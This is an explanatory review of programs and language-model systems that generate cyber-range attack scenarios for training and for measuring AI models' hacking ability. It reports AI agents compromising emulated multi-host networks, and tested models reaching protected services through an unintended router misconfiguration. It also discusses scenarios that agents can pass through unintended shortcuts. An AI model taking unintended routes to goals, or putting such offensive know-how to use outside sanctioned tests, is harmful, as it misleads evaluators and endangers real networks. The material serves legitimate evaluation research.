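# Generating realistic cyber-attack scenarios automatically and in large numbers

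## What a cyber-attack scenario contains and why thousands are wanted

A cyber range is an isolated network of real or virtual machines on which people or programs practise attacking and defending computers. NATO holds large exercises on ranges, companies train security staff on them, and government institutes now use them to measure how well AI models can break into networks. Activity on a range follows a scenario, which consists of a network, the roles played in it, the goals, and at least one way to reach them. Experts have written most scenarios by hand. A scenario generator is a program, which may include a language model, that produces scenarios from a specification. Research groups have begun to build generators that produce hundreds or thousands of scenarios.

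### A shop with three machines

A small company that sells goods online might run three hosts, or machines on a network. A web server displays the shop, an application server processes the orders, and a database holds the customers' records. Firewall rules fix the topology, meaning which hosts and subnetworks connect to which. Outsiders can reach only the web server, the web server can reach the application server, and only the application server can reach the database. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a system for assembling ranges out of vulnerable machines, uses a template with much the same layout, consisting of an outward-facing zone, an internal application network and a data network.

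Suppose that each host runs software with a flaw listed as a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. An exploit is a procedure that uses such a flaw to gain something the attacker should not have. The attacker cannot exploit the database at first because they cannot send messages to it. They first have to compromise the web server, which gives them a foothold (the access an attacker holds after compromising a host). From there they can attack the application server, and then the database. An ordered series of compromises in which each makes the next possible is called an attack chain, and this one has three links. If a careless firewall rule let the web server connect directly to the database, the chain would have only two links, even though the machines and their flaws were the same.

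*Automated Generation of Cybersecurity Exercise Scenarios* (Skandylas and Asplund, 2026) divides a scenario into an execution environment, a set of roles with actors to fill them, and a storyline. The shop's environment is its hosts, their software, the firewall rules and the platform they run on. Its roles might be an attacker, a defender and some ordinary staff, known in the field as red, blue and grey. The storyline sets each party's goals and permitted actions. The attacker starts outside with no password and wins by copying one marked customer record. The defender may disconnect a host but loses points whenever the shop goes down.

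A designer can change which skills a scenario tests without changing the environment, for example by giving the attacker a stolen staff password at the start, or by asking the attacker to alter a price rather than copy a record. Most scenarios for testing also need a scoring rule and a reference attack, which is an attack known to reach the goal. The designer keeps it as proof that the scenario can be solved.

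### Simulation, emulation and hacking puzzles

The shop could be simulated or emulated. In a simulation, actions have programmed effects and no real software runs. For example, a table might list "exploit the application server" as an action that succeeds with probability 0.6 if the attacker already controls the web server. Skandylas and Asplund's simulator works roughly this way, with attacker and defender taking turns and every action using up part of a budget. In an emulation, virtual machines or containers (lightweight isolated compartments on a shared operating system) run the real software, and the attacker has to issue real commands and interpret real error messages.

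Simulation takes few resources, which matters for reinforcement learning, where a program improves by trial and reward over very many attempts. Skandylas and Asplund describe a common compromise in which the agent is trained in the simulator and then evaluated on the virtual machines. They also acknowledge that emulation makes an agent's actions harder to follow, because someone has to add monitoring. Garg, Boualouache and colleagues, in *A Survey of Cyber Range Training Exercise Scenario Description, Generation, and Execution*, trace the distinction between simulation and emulation to a 2013 review of about thirty ranges, few of which had much automation.

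On balance, emulation is better than simulation for testing language models, because a simulator can return only the effects that its programmer foresaw. An agent, in this setting, is a language model that issues commands and reads the results in a loop, and much of its skill lies in interpreting output that nobody prepared for it.

A realistic network needs more than real software. A capture-the-flag task is a self-contained hacking puzzle that the player solves by retrieving a hidden string, the flag. These tasks are appealing because a program can grade an attempt by comparing two strings, as Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the work of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). But the result is close to all-or-nothing, the target is usually Linux, and the network is at best a handful of containers that can all see each other. If the shop's three hosts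 were in a flat network like that, a single scan would find them all and the attacker could go straight for the database. Ghanem also notes that these puzzles lack red herrings, defensive monitoring, and the dull reconnaissance that fills real intrusions but that human players would not enjoy.

Both kinds of test can use more than one machine. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 40 critical flaws in web applications, puts a vulnerable WordPress site in one container and its database in another, yet the task ends with a single exploit. Jiang and colleagues reserve the term "multi-hop" for ranges where the attacker must use earlier footholds to reach targets in separate network segments.

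### What hand construction costs

Zhu and colleagues needed 5 to 24 person-hours to set up one vulnerable application and reproduce an exploit against it, which is the best figure for the smallest part of building a scenario. They could start from a published demonstration of the flaw if there was one, and otherwise worked from the written description and any patch. They had to reproduce the exploit because without one nobody can tell whether a task is hard or broken.

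At that rate, the 40 flaws in the benchmark represent 200 to 960 hours of work. The shop, with three freshly reproduced flaws, would take 15 to 72 hours before any work on firewall rules. A thousand such networks that shared no flaws would take 15,000 to 72,000 hours, or about 8 to 40 working years for one person. Most generators depend on reusing flaws across networks, so that the slowest part of the work is done only once per flaw. Forty reproduced flaws can fill three positions in 59,280 different ways, although many of these would fail as attack chains because one compromise does not supply what the next requires.

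A whole network takes more work to build than its parts. AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Few people have the skills to build realistic ranges, and Ghanem suspects that such ranges are scarce because those people are busy defending real networks, which he thinks is probably the right use of their time. Scenarios also have to be updated to match new threats, which Garg and colleagues describe as labour-intensive.

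Expert attention does not guarantee a correct result either. AISI built Zero Energy with a specialist security firm, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security architecture. But *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a router misconfiguration let the tested models reach protected services without first compromising the outer hosts.

Scenarios designed by hand can include clues that connect different parts of a network, which generated scenarios tend to lack. Ghanem gives the example of a document in one part of a network that reveals the architecture of another part. A designer who understands the whole network can place such a clue where it makes sense. A program that selects flaws from a pool and links them into paths has trouble doing this, and may produce a valid attack path through an unrealistic company.

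### Why a few networks are not enough

Small samples give imprecise scores. In May 2026 AISI was using two ranges. A version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the easier one, *The Last Ones*, in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10. Six successes in ten attempts give a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 88% for the true success rate. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) also includes *The Last Ones*, as a single task with five runs.

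More runs on the same network would narrow that interval without curing the deeper trouble, which is that the interval concerns one network. Suppose that a model's success rate differs from network to network with variance τ², and that single runs on a given network scatter around its rate with average variance σ². For *k* networks drawn at random, with *n* runs on each, the average score has variance

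τ²/*k* + σ²/(*kn*).

Extra runs on the same networks shrink only the second term. If success rates vary across networks with a standard deviation of 0.3, a tester who does 50 runs on each of two networks gets a standard error of more than 0.2, which is nearly useless. One run on each of 100 different networks gives a standard error of at most 0.05. The formula holds only if the networks are separate draws, so a hundred near-copies of the shop would reduce the error much less.

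Published tasks are also prone to contamination, which means a model has been exposed to test material or its answers before the test. People play capture-the-flag puzzles competitively and post their solutions, as Ghanem points out, and those web pages may be in the model's training data. A generator can produce a network after the model's training has ended, so that no web page describes it. This is only a partial remedy if the flaws come from the public catalogue. A new version of the shop tests whether the model can find its way around and link one compromise to the next, but the model may still have memorised each flaw.

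Finally, fixed tests do not last. Zero Energy contained no deliberately planted route, and AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote of it, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. These results show that something changed between the older model and the newer ones, but the success rates cannot rank the two that passed. Generating a thousand easy networks would not fix this, because the same model would solve them all in the same month, so the generator must also be able to make harder ones.

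### One game or a distribution of networks

Research on automated defenders produced an argument for large numbers that does not depend on scores or leaks. In *Network Defense is Not a Game*, Molina-Markham, Winder and Ridley (2021) contrast network defence with the games at which reinforcement learning has succeeded, where the rules stay fixed. In network defence, they argue, good play depends on the attacker's methods, the service that the network must maintain for its users, what the defender is allowed to do, and what the defender wants to protect, and all of these change over time. A program that has mastered one combination of these has therefore mastered only one game out of a large collection.

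They therefore propose to define the task as a probability distribution over network environments. Let *J*(π, *e*) be the expected total reward for a defender following policy π in environment *e*. A conventional benchmark reports *J*(π, *e*₀) for one fixed *e*₀. They would instead measure how *J*(π, *e*) behaves, on average and at the extremes, when *e* is drawn from a stated distribution *D*. Readers can then check *D* to see which attackers and networks the result covers. *D* needs limits because nobody could learn or judge a policy against an attacker who might do anything.

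Scenarios should vary in the behaviour of attackers and ordinary users, the connections and services on the network, what each party can observe, the actions open to the defender, and the rewards. Molina-Markham and colleagues express the distribution as a generative program, which makes random choices as it runs, so that each possible run has a probability. For the shop, the program might randomly choose the number of web servers, the software on each, how often staff copy files between hosts, and whether the intruder hurries or waits. Researchers can fit some of those probabilities to real logs.

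Their evidence is a small experiment on a network of 10 nodes. At each step the defender chose a host and either isolated it or moved it to another network, and it got the highest reward for trapping the attacker among decoys. When the attacker stole data in a standard way, some training runs produced a defender that let it take fake data, while others produced one that mostly lost the real data. The researchers then had the attacker mix in actions that ordinary users also perform. With the same learning algorithm and settings, the attacker stole the real data most of the time.

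The experiment shows that a good result under one set of assumptions is weak evidence of a good result under a slightly different set. It does not show that training on a wide range of scenarios would have prevented the defender's failure, since the defender failed even while training against the deceptive attacker. Results for attackers are limited in the same way, because an agent that has emptied the shop's database has succeeded on only one of the many networks a small company might run.

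### What a generator should be able to do

Any program can print a thousand network diagrams. Skandylas and Asplund, whose own generator builds networks with a logic solver, took a list of six desired properties from earlier work by Russo and colleagues and extended it to seven:

- Extensibility: a user can add new software, hardware or vulnerabilities without rebuilding the generator. When a flaw in a popular web server becomes public, next week's shops should be able to include it.
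- Modularity: the parts fit together as they are. The same database host should serve a shop or a clinic without custom work.
- Solvability, which combines the ability to validate the environment with the ability to test how the scenario runs.
- Scalability: the method copes with scenarios of different sizes, so that three hosts can become three hundred.
- Difficulty: scenarios take varying amounts of effort to complete.
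- Variety: networks differ in their elements, their topology and the kind of organisation they represent. Renaming the hosts does not count.
- Compatibility: the generator relies on standard, widely supported deployment tools, so that other groups can run what it produces.

Some of these requirements conflict. A generator that combines parts more freely will more often produce a network where the attack chain breaks, so each product needs more checking. The list also grew out of exercises that train people and software agents, and it omits a requirement that matters a great deal when scenarios are used for scoring, which is that a scenario should have no unintended solutions, or ways to succeed without the skill it was meant to test. Jiang and colleagues note that a recorded attack proves that one route exists but does not rule out others. If a generator builds the shop but leaves a copy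 of the marked customer record in a setup file on the web server, the three-link reference attack still works and the scenario passes as solvable. An agent that simply opens the file will then be recorded as having compromised three machines.

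## Building networks from rules and constraints

Programs could assemble scenarios long before language models could write them. A designer states rules about which machines, software and connections may go together, and the program finds a network that satisfies them. Garg and colleagues identified 107 studies from 2010 to 2025 on languages for describing scenarios, programs that generate them and platforms that run them. Most of the older tools build what a person has designed. Only the few that fill in part of the design can produce many different networks from one description.

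### Describing a scenario so that a program can build it

*Cybersecurity Education and Training Support System* (Beuran, Pham and colleagues, 2018) presents CyRIS, a tool that builds networks from a text file listing the machines, the work to do on each, and the number of copies to make. The example file asks for a desktop computer and a web server. On the desktop, CyRIS creates a user account, installs a program for inspecting network traffic, makes 123 login attempts as a mock attack, and runs a harmless process that uses 45% of the processor, as malware might. It then clones the pair 30 times. The developers tested CyRIS with setups for up to 600 participants, but the clones differ in little beyond their addresses and login details, so all 600 would practise on copies of the same network. In the variance formula given earlier, CyRIS allows more runs (*n*) but keeps the number of networks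 (*k*) at one.

*Automating the Generation of Cyber Range Virtual Scenarios with VSDL* (Costa, Russo and Armando, 2020) presents a virtual scenario description language, VSDL, that lets a designer leave more open and state only the requirements that matter. For instance, a phone might need a disk of at most 8 GB, a processor no faster than 2 GHz, and either of two versions of Android. Requirements can also change over time, so that the phone leaves the laboratory network at some point and joins the one in the meeting room.

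A compiler translates all of this into formulas about whole numbers and passes them to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values make a set of logical and arithmetic formulas true. The compiler also adds the limits of the user's cloud account, so that the solver rejects networks the account cannot run. If the solver finds such values, another program converts them into deployment scripts. If there are none, the requirements either contradict each other or exceed the account's limits, and the designer can find out which by running the solver again without the limits.

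The solver checks only the description, which can be consistent even when the deployed machines are broken. CRACK, a framework from the same research group, first checks a scenario against its training objectives, then deploys it and automatically tests whether the running system behaves as specified (Russo, Costa and Armando, *Building next generation Cyber Ranges with CRACK*, 2020). *Scenario design and validation for next generation cyber ranges* (2018), an earlier paper from the group, links the two checks by deriving the test cases from a proof that the design meets its goals. For example, if the proof for the online shop relies on the web server being able to contact the application server, a test can attempt that connection on the deployed machines.

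*ScenarioForge* (2026) points out that CRACK still needs a person to write each blueprint by hand. Skandylas and Asplund likewise criticize description languages in general because each specification yields only one scenario.

### Random choice from a catalogue

*Security Scenario Generator (SecGen)* (Schreuders, Shaw and colleagues, 2017) describes a tool that chooses some parts of a scenario itself, from a catalogue of over 100 modules. Of these, 24 add vulnerabilities, and the rest add things such as secure services, user accounts, company names and encoded messages. Each vulnerability module is labelled with the access an attacker needs, the privileges they gain, and any software the module cannot coexist with. A designer might ask for one flaw that gives an outsider a user account and a second that turns a user account into full control. SecGen filters the catalogue by the labels and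 picks at random from the modules that remain.

SecGen was designed to stop students from copying each other's answers. Skandylas and Asplund class it as a tool for generating single machines, but Schreuders and colleagues had already used it to build small networks. In one, students had to breach a web server before they could reach an intranet server and a desktop. SecGen can also invent a company name and a list of employees and reuse them across websites and accounts, which gives the machines a little of the shared background that a human designer would provide.

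SecGen's filters check each flaw separately, and the designer has to choose filters that add up to an attack chain. ALPACA (Eckroth, Chen and colleagues, 2019) uses a logic engine to find the chain. The user supplies a starting state, such as access to a database, and a goal state, such as a command line with full control of the machine. ALPACA then searches for flaws that lead from one to the other and writes the configuration files. According to Skandylas and Asplund, it produces a single machine whose flaws form a lattice, a diagram of which compromises an attacker must achieve before others.

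Nakata and Otsuka, in *CyExec∗*, keep the outline of an attack fixed and vary the steps. They draw the attack as a graph whose points are milestones, such as "the attacker controls the server", and whose arrows are ways to get from one milestone to the next. No path loops back, and each path from start to finish is a separate scenario. They list seven flaws that each let an attacker run commands on a deliberately vulnerable machine, so any of them can be used for the same step.

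If any of *b* interchangeable steps can complete each of *m* stages, there are *b*^*m* scenarios. Ten stages with seven options each would give about 282 million scenarios, but the attacker would pass the same ten milestones in the same order in all of them. Nakata and Otsuka ran a case with two stages and two options at each, and all four scenarios worked. The pandemic prevented a planned trial with students. Skandylas and Asplund object that people can learn only so much from rearrangements of the same fragments, and they set out to vary the network as well.

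### Listing every valid network

Their generator starts from a short specification that gives a type of layout, the number of subsystems of each kind, and constraints between them. A subsystem is a group of hosts that do one job. Their example specifies a group of client computers with a server, a group of microservices (small programs that together provide one application), and a login service. The constraints require the login service to accompany each of the other two. The layout can be either a flat network with a single router or a "collapsed core", a common office design in which one layer of routers serves as both backbone and distribution layer.

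The generator translates the specification into the language of Alloy, a model finder. It takes rules about objects and their relations and lists every arrangement that satisfies them, up to a chosen size. In effect, Alloy creates a yes-or-no variable for each possible fact, such as "router 1 has a link to router 2", and builds a formula that is true exactly when the facts obey the rules. Each set of values that makes the formula true describes one valid network.

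In the translation, the rule that the login service must accompany the microservices means that the network must contain both or neither, and that their routers must be directly linked. If each of the three subsystems has its own router, the login service's router must link to the other two. The only open choice is whether those two also link to each other, and Alloy returns both versions. This is the main difference from VSDL, which gives the user one network that satisfies the requirements.

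The generator then repeats the procedure inside each subsystem. A specification for the client-server type lists the roles (web server, client, database), the functions each role performs, the software that can perform them, and which roles communicate. For example, Apache or Tomcat can host the website, and PostgreSQL or MariaDB can run the database. Alloy lists the valid combinations.

The generator adds vulnerabilities only after Alloy has chosen the software. It attaches the flaws recorded for that software, and each record lists the capabilities an attacker needs to exploit the flaw and the capabilities the attacker gains. For example, one flaw in the web server gives initial access to any attacker who can reach the server. Another, in a standard Linux program for running commands with another user's rights, gives full control to an attacker who already has initial access. A program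 can use these records to work out which compromises make which others possible.

### One lock and one key

Skandylas and Asplund give their scenarios a plot, which vulnerabilities alone don't provide, by borrowing from video games, where a locked door makes the player explore until they find the key. On a computer network, the key might be a password or a cryptographic login key that the attacker finds in a file, and the lock might be a firewall rule that the attacker can change only with that credential.

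The worked example uses three subsystems, here called A, B and C, each behind its own router, with links between all three routers. The generator must place one lock, one key and one objective.

1. It picks a router at random, in this case C's, and a random subset of that router's links, in this case the links to A's and B's routers. It reroutes both links through a lock.
2. It temporarily removes the lock, which splits the network into two regions, {A, B} and {C}. It picks {A, B} at random, makes A the attacker's starting point and puts the key in B.
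3. It puts the lock back, which reconnects C.
4. It draws a location for the objective, with odds that favour subsystems containing neither the start nor the key. The draw gives C.

The attacker therefore starts in A, must find the key in B, and can then open the lock and complete the objective in C. If the generator had picked {C} in the second step, both the start and the key would have been in C, and the objective would probably have been in A or B. Either way, the attacker can get the key before needing it. A generator that fixed the start in A and then put the key in one of the three subsystems at random would place it behind the lock it opens a third of the time.

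### Why a solution always exists

The same reasoning applies to any number of locks. Removing all the locks splits the network into regions. Let *R*₀ be the region containing the attacker's starting point. At step *i*, the generator chooses a lock that borders *R*ᵢ₋₁, puts its key in a subsystem inside *R*ᵢ₋₁, and forms *R*ᵢ by adding the regions on the other side of the lock.

The attacker can reach all of *R*₀, because no locks remain inside it. If the attacker can reach all of *R*ᵢ₋₁, they can collect the *i*-th key, open the *i*-th lock and reach the rest of *R*ᵢ. By induction, they can reach every region that the generator adds. The network was connected before the generator added locks, so some lock borders the reachable area as long as part of the network remains outside it. The process therefore ends only when the reachable area covers the whole network. No two locks can each block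 access to the other's key, because the generator places each key where the attacker can reach it with the earlier keys alone.

The argument holds only if there are as many keys as locks. The published pseudocode takes keys and locks as separate inputs, and with too few keys, an objective could land in a region that never opens.

Once an attacker reaches a subsystem, they must also be able to take the key from one of its hosts. The generator works out everything an attacker could achieve inside the subsystem. It starts with a set *K* of capabilities, which may be empty, and a list of tasks, each with prerequisites and rewards. Whenever *K* contains all of a task's prerequisites, the generator adds the task's rewards to *K*. It stops when a full pass through the list adds nothing. It then ties the key or objective to a capability from *K*, which guarantees that some sequence of tasks leads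 to it.

In one example, the attacker can reach host 2 and use that to gain access to it. From there they can reach host 1 and extract information. The generator attaches the objective to the access on host 2 and the key to the information on host 1. The attacker then needs three tasks to complete the objective and five to obtain the key, and the first two tasks are the same for both.

### What the guarantee assumes once real software runs

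The proof is complete for simulated networks because the simulator uses the same rules as the proof. For virtual machines, Skandylas and Asplund add the conditions that every listed vulnerability has a working exploit and that no exploit cuts connections or takes hosts down.

The second condition is stricter than it may look. The calculation above only ever adds to *K*, so it assumes that an attacker never loses a capability, but real attackers do. For example, an exploit that crashes the web server may also destroy the only route to the application server, which stops the attack partway. Small failure rates also compound. If each of ten required exploits works on the deployed machines with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the planned route works in only about 60% of the scenarios judged solvable.

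The proof also does not establish whether the attacker needs the key. The generator gives known vulnerabilities to both its routers and its hosts. An attacker who could take over the router that enforces a lock might rewrite the firewall rule and get through without the key, which would be an unintended solution to a scenario that had passed as solvable.

Someone also has to write a set-up script by hand for each piece of software, flaw and kind of key, and a mistake in one script would recur in every network that uses it. Skandylas and Asplund evaluate how fast the generator runs and what its networks look like, but they report no attacks on deployed machines. So the conditions are reasonable, but nobody has shown how often the generated networks meet them.

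### Eleven million networks from fewer than twenty flaws

The number of valid networks grows very quickly with size. Skandylas and Asplund counted them for combinations of their three subsystem types:

| Subsystems | Hosts | Topologies | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 13 | 27 | 15,552 |
| 8 | 22 | 499 | 287,424 |
| 10 | 27 | 3,392 | 1,953,792 |
| 12 | 32 | 19,974 | 11,505,024 |

Each network can also support many storylines, because the locks, keys and objectives can go in different places. The researchers prepared a dataset of 100,000 networks and measured how much the networks differ and how many tasks each requires.

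In each row of the table, the number of networks is 576 times the number of topologies. If each subsystem's contents were chosen independently, that multiplier would rise with the number of subsystems. Because it stays constant, it seems that contents are chosen once for each of the three types and shared by all subsystems of that type. If so, the whole increase from 15,552 to 11.5 million networks comes from rearranging connections. The three types have fewer than twenty vulnerability entries between them, so an agent that can exploit all of those only has to navigate the network. The collection is therefore a decent test of navigation but covers only a narrow range of exploitation. Adding a flaw to the specification takes only a line or two, but someone still has to supply the corresponding software and a working exploit.

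Running the generator in small batches should avoid most of the slowdown in its published timings. It took 46 seconds to produce 25 networks and 1,000 seconds to produce 125. Alloy accounted for under 3 seconds in both cases. Nearly all the extra time went on placing locks, keys and objectives, which took 39 seconds for the small batch and 972 for the large one. That is 25 times as long for five times as many networks, so the time grows with the square of the batch size. At that rate, a single batch of 100,000 would take about 20 years, whereas 4,000 batches of 25 would take about two days. The slowdown probably comes from the code rather than the method, because nothing in the published algorithms makes one network's storyline depend on another's.

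### Choosing the goal before the flaws

Skandylas and Asplund fill a network with flaws and then look for places where a goal would be reachable. A generator can also start with the goals and plant flaws that lead to them. In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) took this approach for MHBench, a benchmark of 40 emulated networks with 22 to 50 hosts each. They designed ten topologies by hand, including one modelled on the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax, and generated the other 30.

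One program creates two to four subnetworks, makes one outward-facing, and connects them at random. It puts 7 to 15 hosts in each and marks 30% of the hosts outside the outward-facing subnetwork as goals. It then draws a path from the attacker to every goal. Where the path moves between hosts, the program plants a random flaw or a mistake such as a password left in a readable file. Where the attacker needs more privileges on a host, it plants a flaw that grants them. A separate verifier confirms that each goal has a valid path.

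Like the lock-and-key method, this method guarantees a route, but it is simpler. A possible drawback is that vulnerabilities appear only where a path needs them, so a vulnerable host is a strong hint that the attacker is going the right way. The hint is less reliable in the hand-built Equifax network, where one of the vulnerable web servers leads nowhere. The connections between the generated subnetworks also allow all traffic, which removes an obstacle that a real intruder would face.

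A third option is to generate the network and the attack together. *Adversary Tactic Driven Scenario and Terrain Generation with Partial Infrastructure Specification* (Ruman et al., 2024) proposes an algorithm for this. Ruman and colleagues checked its results by computing the possible attacks on each generated network and comparing them with the intended scenario.

### What happened when agents attacked MHBench

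Unlike the Linköping dataset, MHBench has a record of agents attacking the running machines. In 2025, Singer and colleagues used it to test Incalmo, their own attack system. In Incalmo, a language model chooses among five high-level tasks, and conventional programs carry them out: scanning a network, moving to another host, gaining privileges, searching a host for information, and copying data out. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, Incalmo succeeded on 37 of the 40 networks, compared with 3 for the strongest earlier type of system, in which the same model wrote its own commands.

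To succeed, a system only had to capture at least one critical host or data file in at least one of five attempts on an undefended network. Even with its five attempts pooled, Incalmo captured every critical asset on only 9 of the 40 networks. But it captured at least one in all five attempts on 28 networks, so its 37 successes were not mostly luck. The figure of 3 is for a single earlier system, because Singer and colleagues tried the others on only ten networks, where those systems captured nothing.

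These results are out of date, since the models are from 2025 and newer ones have solved AISI's far harder Zero Energy range. Incalmo's failures are still relevant to generating networks. The three networks it failed on all required the attacker to scan once from outside and again from inside, and the planner did not seem to account for a scan giving different results from different places. A flat network could not have exposed this weakness, because a scan from any host there finds the same neighbours.

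Experiments on emulated networks are also slow and expensive. Each attempt took up to 75 minutes and cost up to $15 in model fees. Singer and colleagues calculated that testing nine systems with ten models on all 40 networks, five times each, could cost $270,000 and take 937 days, so they ran only some of those tests.

### Networks for simulators

A reinforcement learner that needed a million attempts, at 75 minutes each, would take more than 140 years on one emulated network. A simulated attack takes a tiny fraction of a second. A new simulated network also takes almost no work to create because it is only data, so nobody has to install an operating system or find a working exploit.

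Two widely used simulators are NASim, which models attacks on a network, and CybORG, which has both an attacker and a defender. NASim includes a generator that chooses each host's operating system and services, and the firewall rules, based on settings such as the number of hosts. Skandylas and Asplund wrote their own simulator because existing simulators did not let them change firewall and routing rules during a run and had little support for keys and objectives. Their simulator works at two levels of detail. At the coarse level, obtaining a key is a single action that succeeds with some probability, while at the fine level the attacker must scan the subsystem, exploit particular services and search for the key.

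The logic solver doesn't supply those probabilities, so someone has to choose them, along with the cost of every action and each side's budget. These choices can matter more than the network. Suppose that an attacker needs ten successful actions, can retry after a failure, and has the budget for 14 actions in total. If each action succeeds with probability 0.9, the attacker wins about 99% of the time. If the probability is 0.6, they win about 28% of the time on the same network. The solvability proof holds in both cases because it shows only that a route exists, not that the attacker can complete it within budget.

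Whether skill learned in a simulator carries over to real software therefore has to be tested. A direct test would be to train agents on simulated networks, deploy the same networks as virtual machines, and compare each agent's expected reward *J*(π, *e*) in the two versions. Skandylas and Asplund have most of what this requires, since both of their platforms accept the same scenario. But they did not train any agents, so their results provide no evidence for the common plan of training in simulation and evaluating in emulation.

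Incalmo provides some indirect, discouraging evidence. The five tasks that its planner chooses from are much like the actions in a simulator, except that real programs carry them out on real machines. Singer and colleagues tried ten language models as planners on ten of the networks, and each succeeded on six to nine of them. When they replaced the five tasks with 19 smaller ready-made ones, such as reading a file or running one particular exploit, all ten models failed on all ten networks.

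So the size of the available actions made the difference between mostly succeeding and never succeeding, even though no model had to write a command from scratch. In the earlier type of system, models did write their own commands. On the two networks that Singer and colleagues analysed closely, 47% to 90% of that system's actions were irrelevant to the goal, and another 6% to 41% were relevant but executed incorrectly. A simulator with large, well-defined actions hides both kinds of error. Newer models make fewer of these errors, which may have narrowed the gap, but a high score in a simulator is still mainly evidence that an agent can plan.

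## Language models that write scenarios from a description

Every generator in the previous section needs a specialist to write its input, whether that is a VSDL requirement, a rule for Alloy or a labelled catalogue entry. A language model could start from ordinary English: "Build a small online shop with a web server, an application server and a database, and let outsiders reach only the web server." The model looks up the range platform's documentation, turns the request into a specification in the platform's format and submits it to a checker. The platform then starts the machines. If the checker or the platform reports an error, the model revises the specification and tries again.

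### Scenarios on paper

In the earliest work, the model wrote only the scenario's story, without setting up the machines to run it. This alone saves substantial work. *AEGIS* (2026), a paper on generating attack paths with language models, reports that experts spent up to 30 person-months on two attack paths for a three-day scenario in a 2025 exercise on defending critical infrastructure.

In *Applications of LLMs for Generating Cyber Security Exercise Scenarios*, Yamin, Hashmi and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's GPT models to write exercise scenarios with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. GPT models and human experts then reviewed the scenarios for realism. Yamin and colleagues treat hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up, as an advantage because it can produce threats that nobody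 has seen yet. That makes sense for a discussion exercise, where a facilitator can work around an odd detail, but an invented package name in a configuration file stops the installation.

Skandylas and Asplund object that scenarios written by language models have no execution environment or machine-readable specification, so someone still has to work out the details and automate the deployment. They cite only one language-model work for this, Yamin and colleagues' paper, and the objection applies to it because its scenarios are narratives, which an agent cannot attack.

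Narratives that a model improvises during an exercise can also be hard to reproduce. *Evaluating ASCERT* tested a Norwegian prototype that lets users choose responses and see the consequences, with scenarios based on the Colonial Pipeline, Equifax and SolarWinds attacks. The scenarios were varied and suited their context, but repeated runs on the same input did not reliably match. Two people may therefore face different tests, and nobody can run the same scenario several times to separate luck from skill. A generator that saves a finished specification avoids this because everyone can run the same file.

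### Looking up the platform's rules

*ARCER* (Lupinacci, Blefari and colleagues, 2025) describes ARCeR, a system built around Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet that turns an English request into a running cyber range. The researchers tested it on CyRIS, the tool that builds networks from a text file and clones them. They gave ARCeR 28 pages of documentation, split into overlapping pieces of 1,000 characters. When the model queries the documentation, a search program finds 20 candidate pieces and passes on 8.

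The search program at first chose the pieces most similar to the question, and often returned the same piece several times. Lupinacci and colleagues switched to a rule called maximal marginal relevance, which penalises repetition. Each new piece *d* is the one with the highest value of

λ · sim(*d*, *q*) − (1 − λ) · max sim(*d*, *s*),

where *q* is the question, *s* ranges over the pieces already chosen, and λ was 0.5. Suppose that the first piece describes firewall settings and has an exact duplicate. If the duplicate's similarity to the question is 0.9, it scores 0.45 − 0.5 = −0.05. A piece on user accounts with similarity 0.6 to the question and 0.2 to the first piece scores 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so the model gets that one instead.

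On ten simple requests, the model alone produced no correct files, even though the prompt included details of the CyRIS syntax. With retrieval, it produced six. Three of the four failures were formatting mistakes, such as wrong indentation, and the fourth occurred because the user had left out information that CyRIS requires. The full system got all ten right because it also submits each file to CyRIS's syntax checker, reads the errors and can ask the user for missing information.

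Experts then wrote 20 harder requests. ARCeR produced a syntactically valid file for 18 of them within three attempts, and 13 of those files were correct in every respect. Of the other five, two lacked an important feature, such as an attack that CyRIS was supposed to stage, and three had small errors, such as a changed username. Some requests called only for a file and others for a deployed range, so at most 18 networks ran. Lupinacci and colleagues do not report any attacks on them.

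ARCeR is supposed to work with any platform once someone swaps the documents, but it was tested only on CyRIS. It also cannot detect impossible requests in advance. CyRIS supported only one network layout at the time, so if a user asked for another, ARCeR might write a file anyway and fail when the machines were due to start.

### What an error message is worth

ARCeR's results suggest that the error messages helped a great deal. It succeeded on 4 of the 20 requests at the first attempt, 9 of the remaining 16 at the second, and 5 of the remaining 7 at the third. If the success rate had stayed at 20%, three attempts would have produced about 10 successes rather than 18. The rate rose even though the requests left for later attempts were presumably harder.

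In *AgentCyTE* (Rodriguez, Acosta and colleagues, 2025), language models wrote configuration files for CORE, an open-source network emulator. When a file failed, the models tended to propose the same correction repeatedly, whether or not it had worked. Before changing anything, the model must therefore list several possible causes, such as a missing section, a mistyped attribute or a count that doesn't add up. It writes a different fix for each cause, and a validator tests them all. The system keeps the best fix and records which kinds of fix worked. It allows six rounds with up to five fixes in each.

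Rodriguez and colleagues tested 100 files per model. In a single attempt, 17% of Claude's files were valid, compared with 19% of GPT-4's and 28% of those from GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model. With the loop, the figures for files written from scratch rose to 84%, 92% and 94%, respectively. Small edits to an existing file succeeded 95% to 99% of the time.

These gains are harder to interpret than ARCeR's because the experiment didn't compare the loop with plain repetition, so it doesn't show how much the list of causes contributed. Six rounds of five fixes give a model 30 more chances. If GPT-4 had started afresh 30 times, with an independent 19% chance of producing a valid file each time, it would have produced at least one 99.8% of the time, which is better than the loop achieved. The real figure would probably be lower, since a model that gets the format wrong once is likely to get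 it wrong again.

"Valid" also means less here than it did for ARCeR. Rodriguez and colleagues checked the files against a schema, a formal list of the elements and values that a file may contain, and left checks with the running emulator for later. A version of the shop in which no customer could reach the web server might therefore pass. The rules that the system learned also concern what a file may contain. For example, a traffic pattern must be "continuous", "periodic", "burst", "poisson" or "ramp". The researchers conclude that the models learn which values are permitted without understanding what the values mean.

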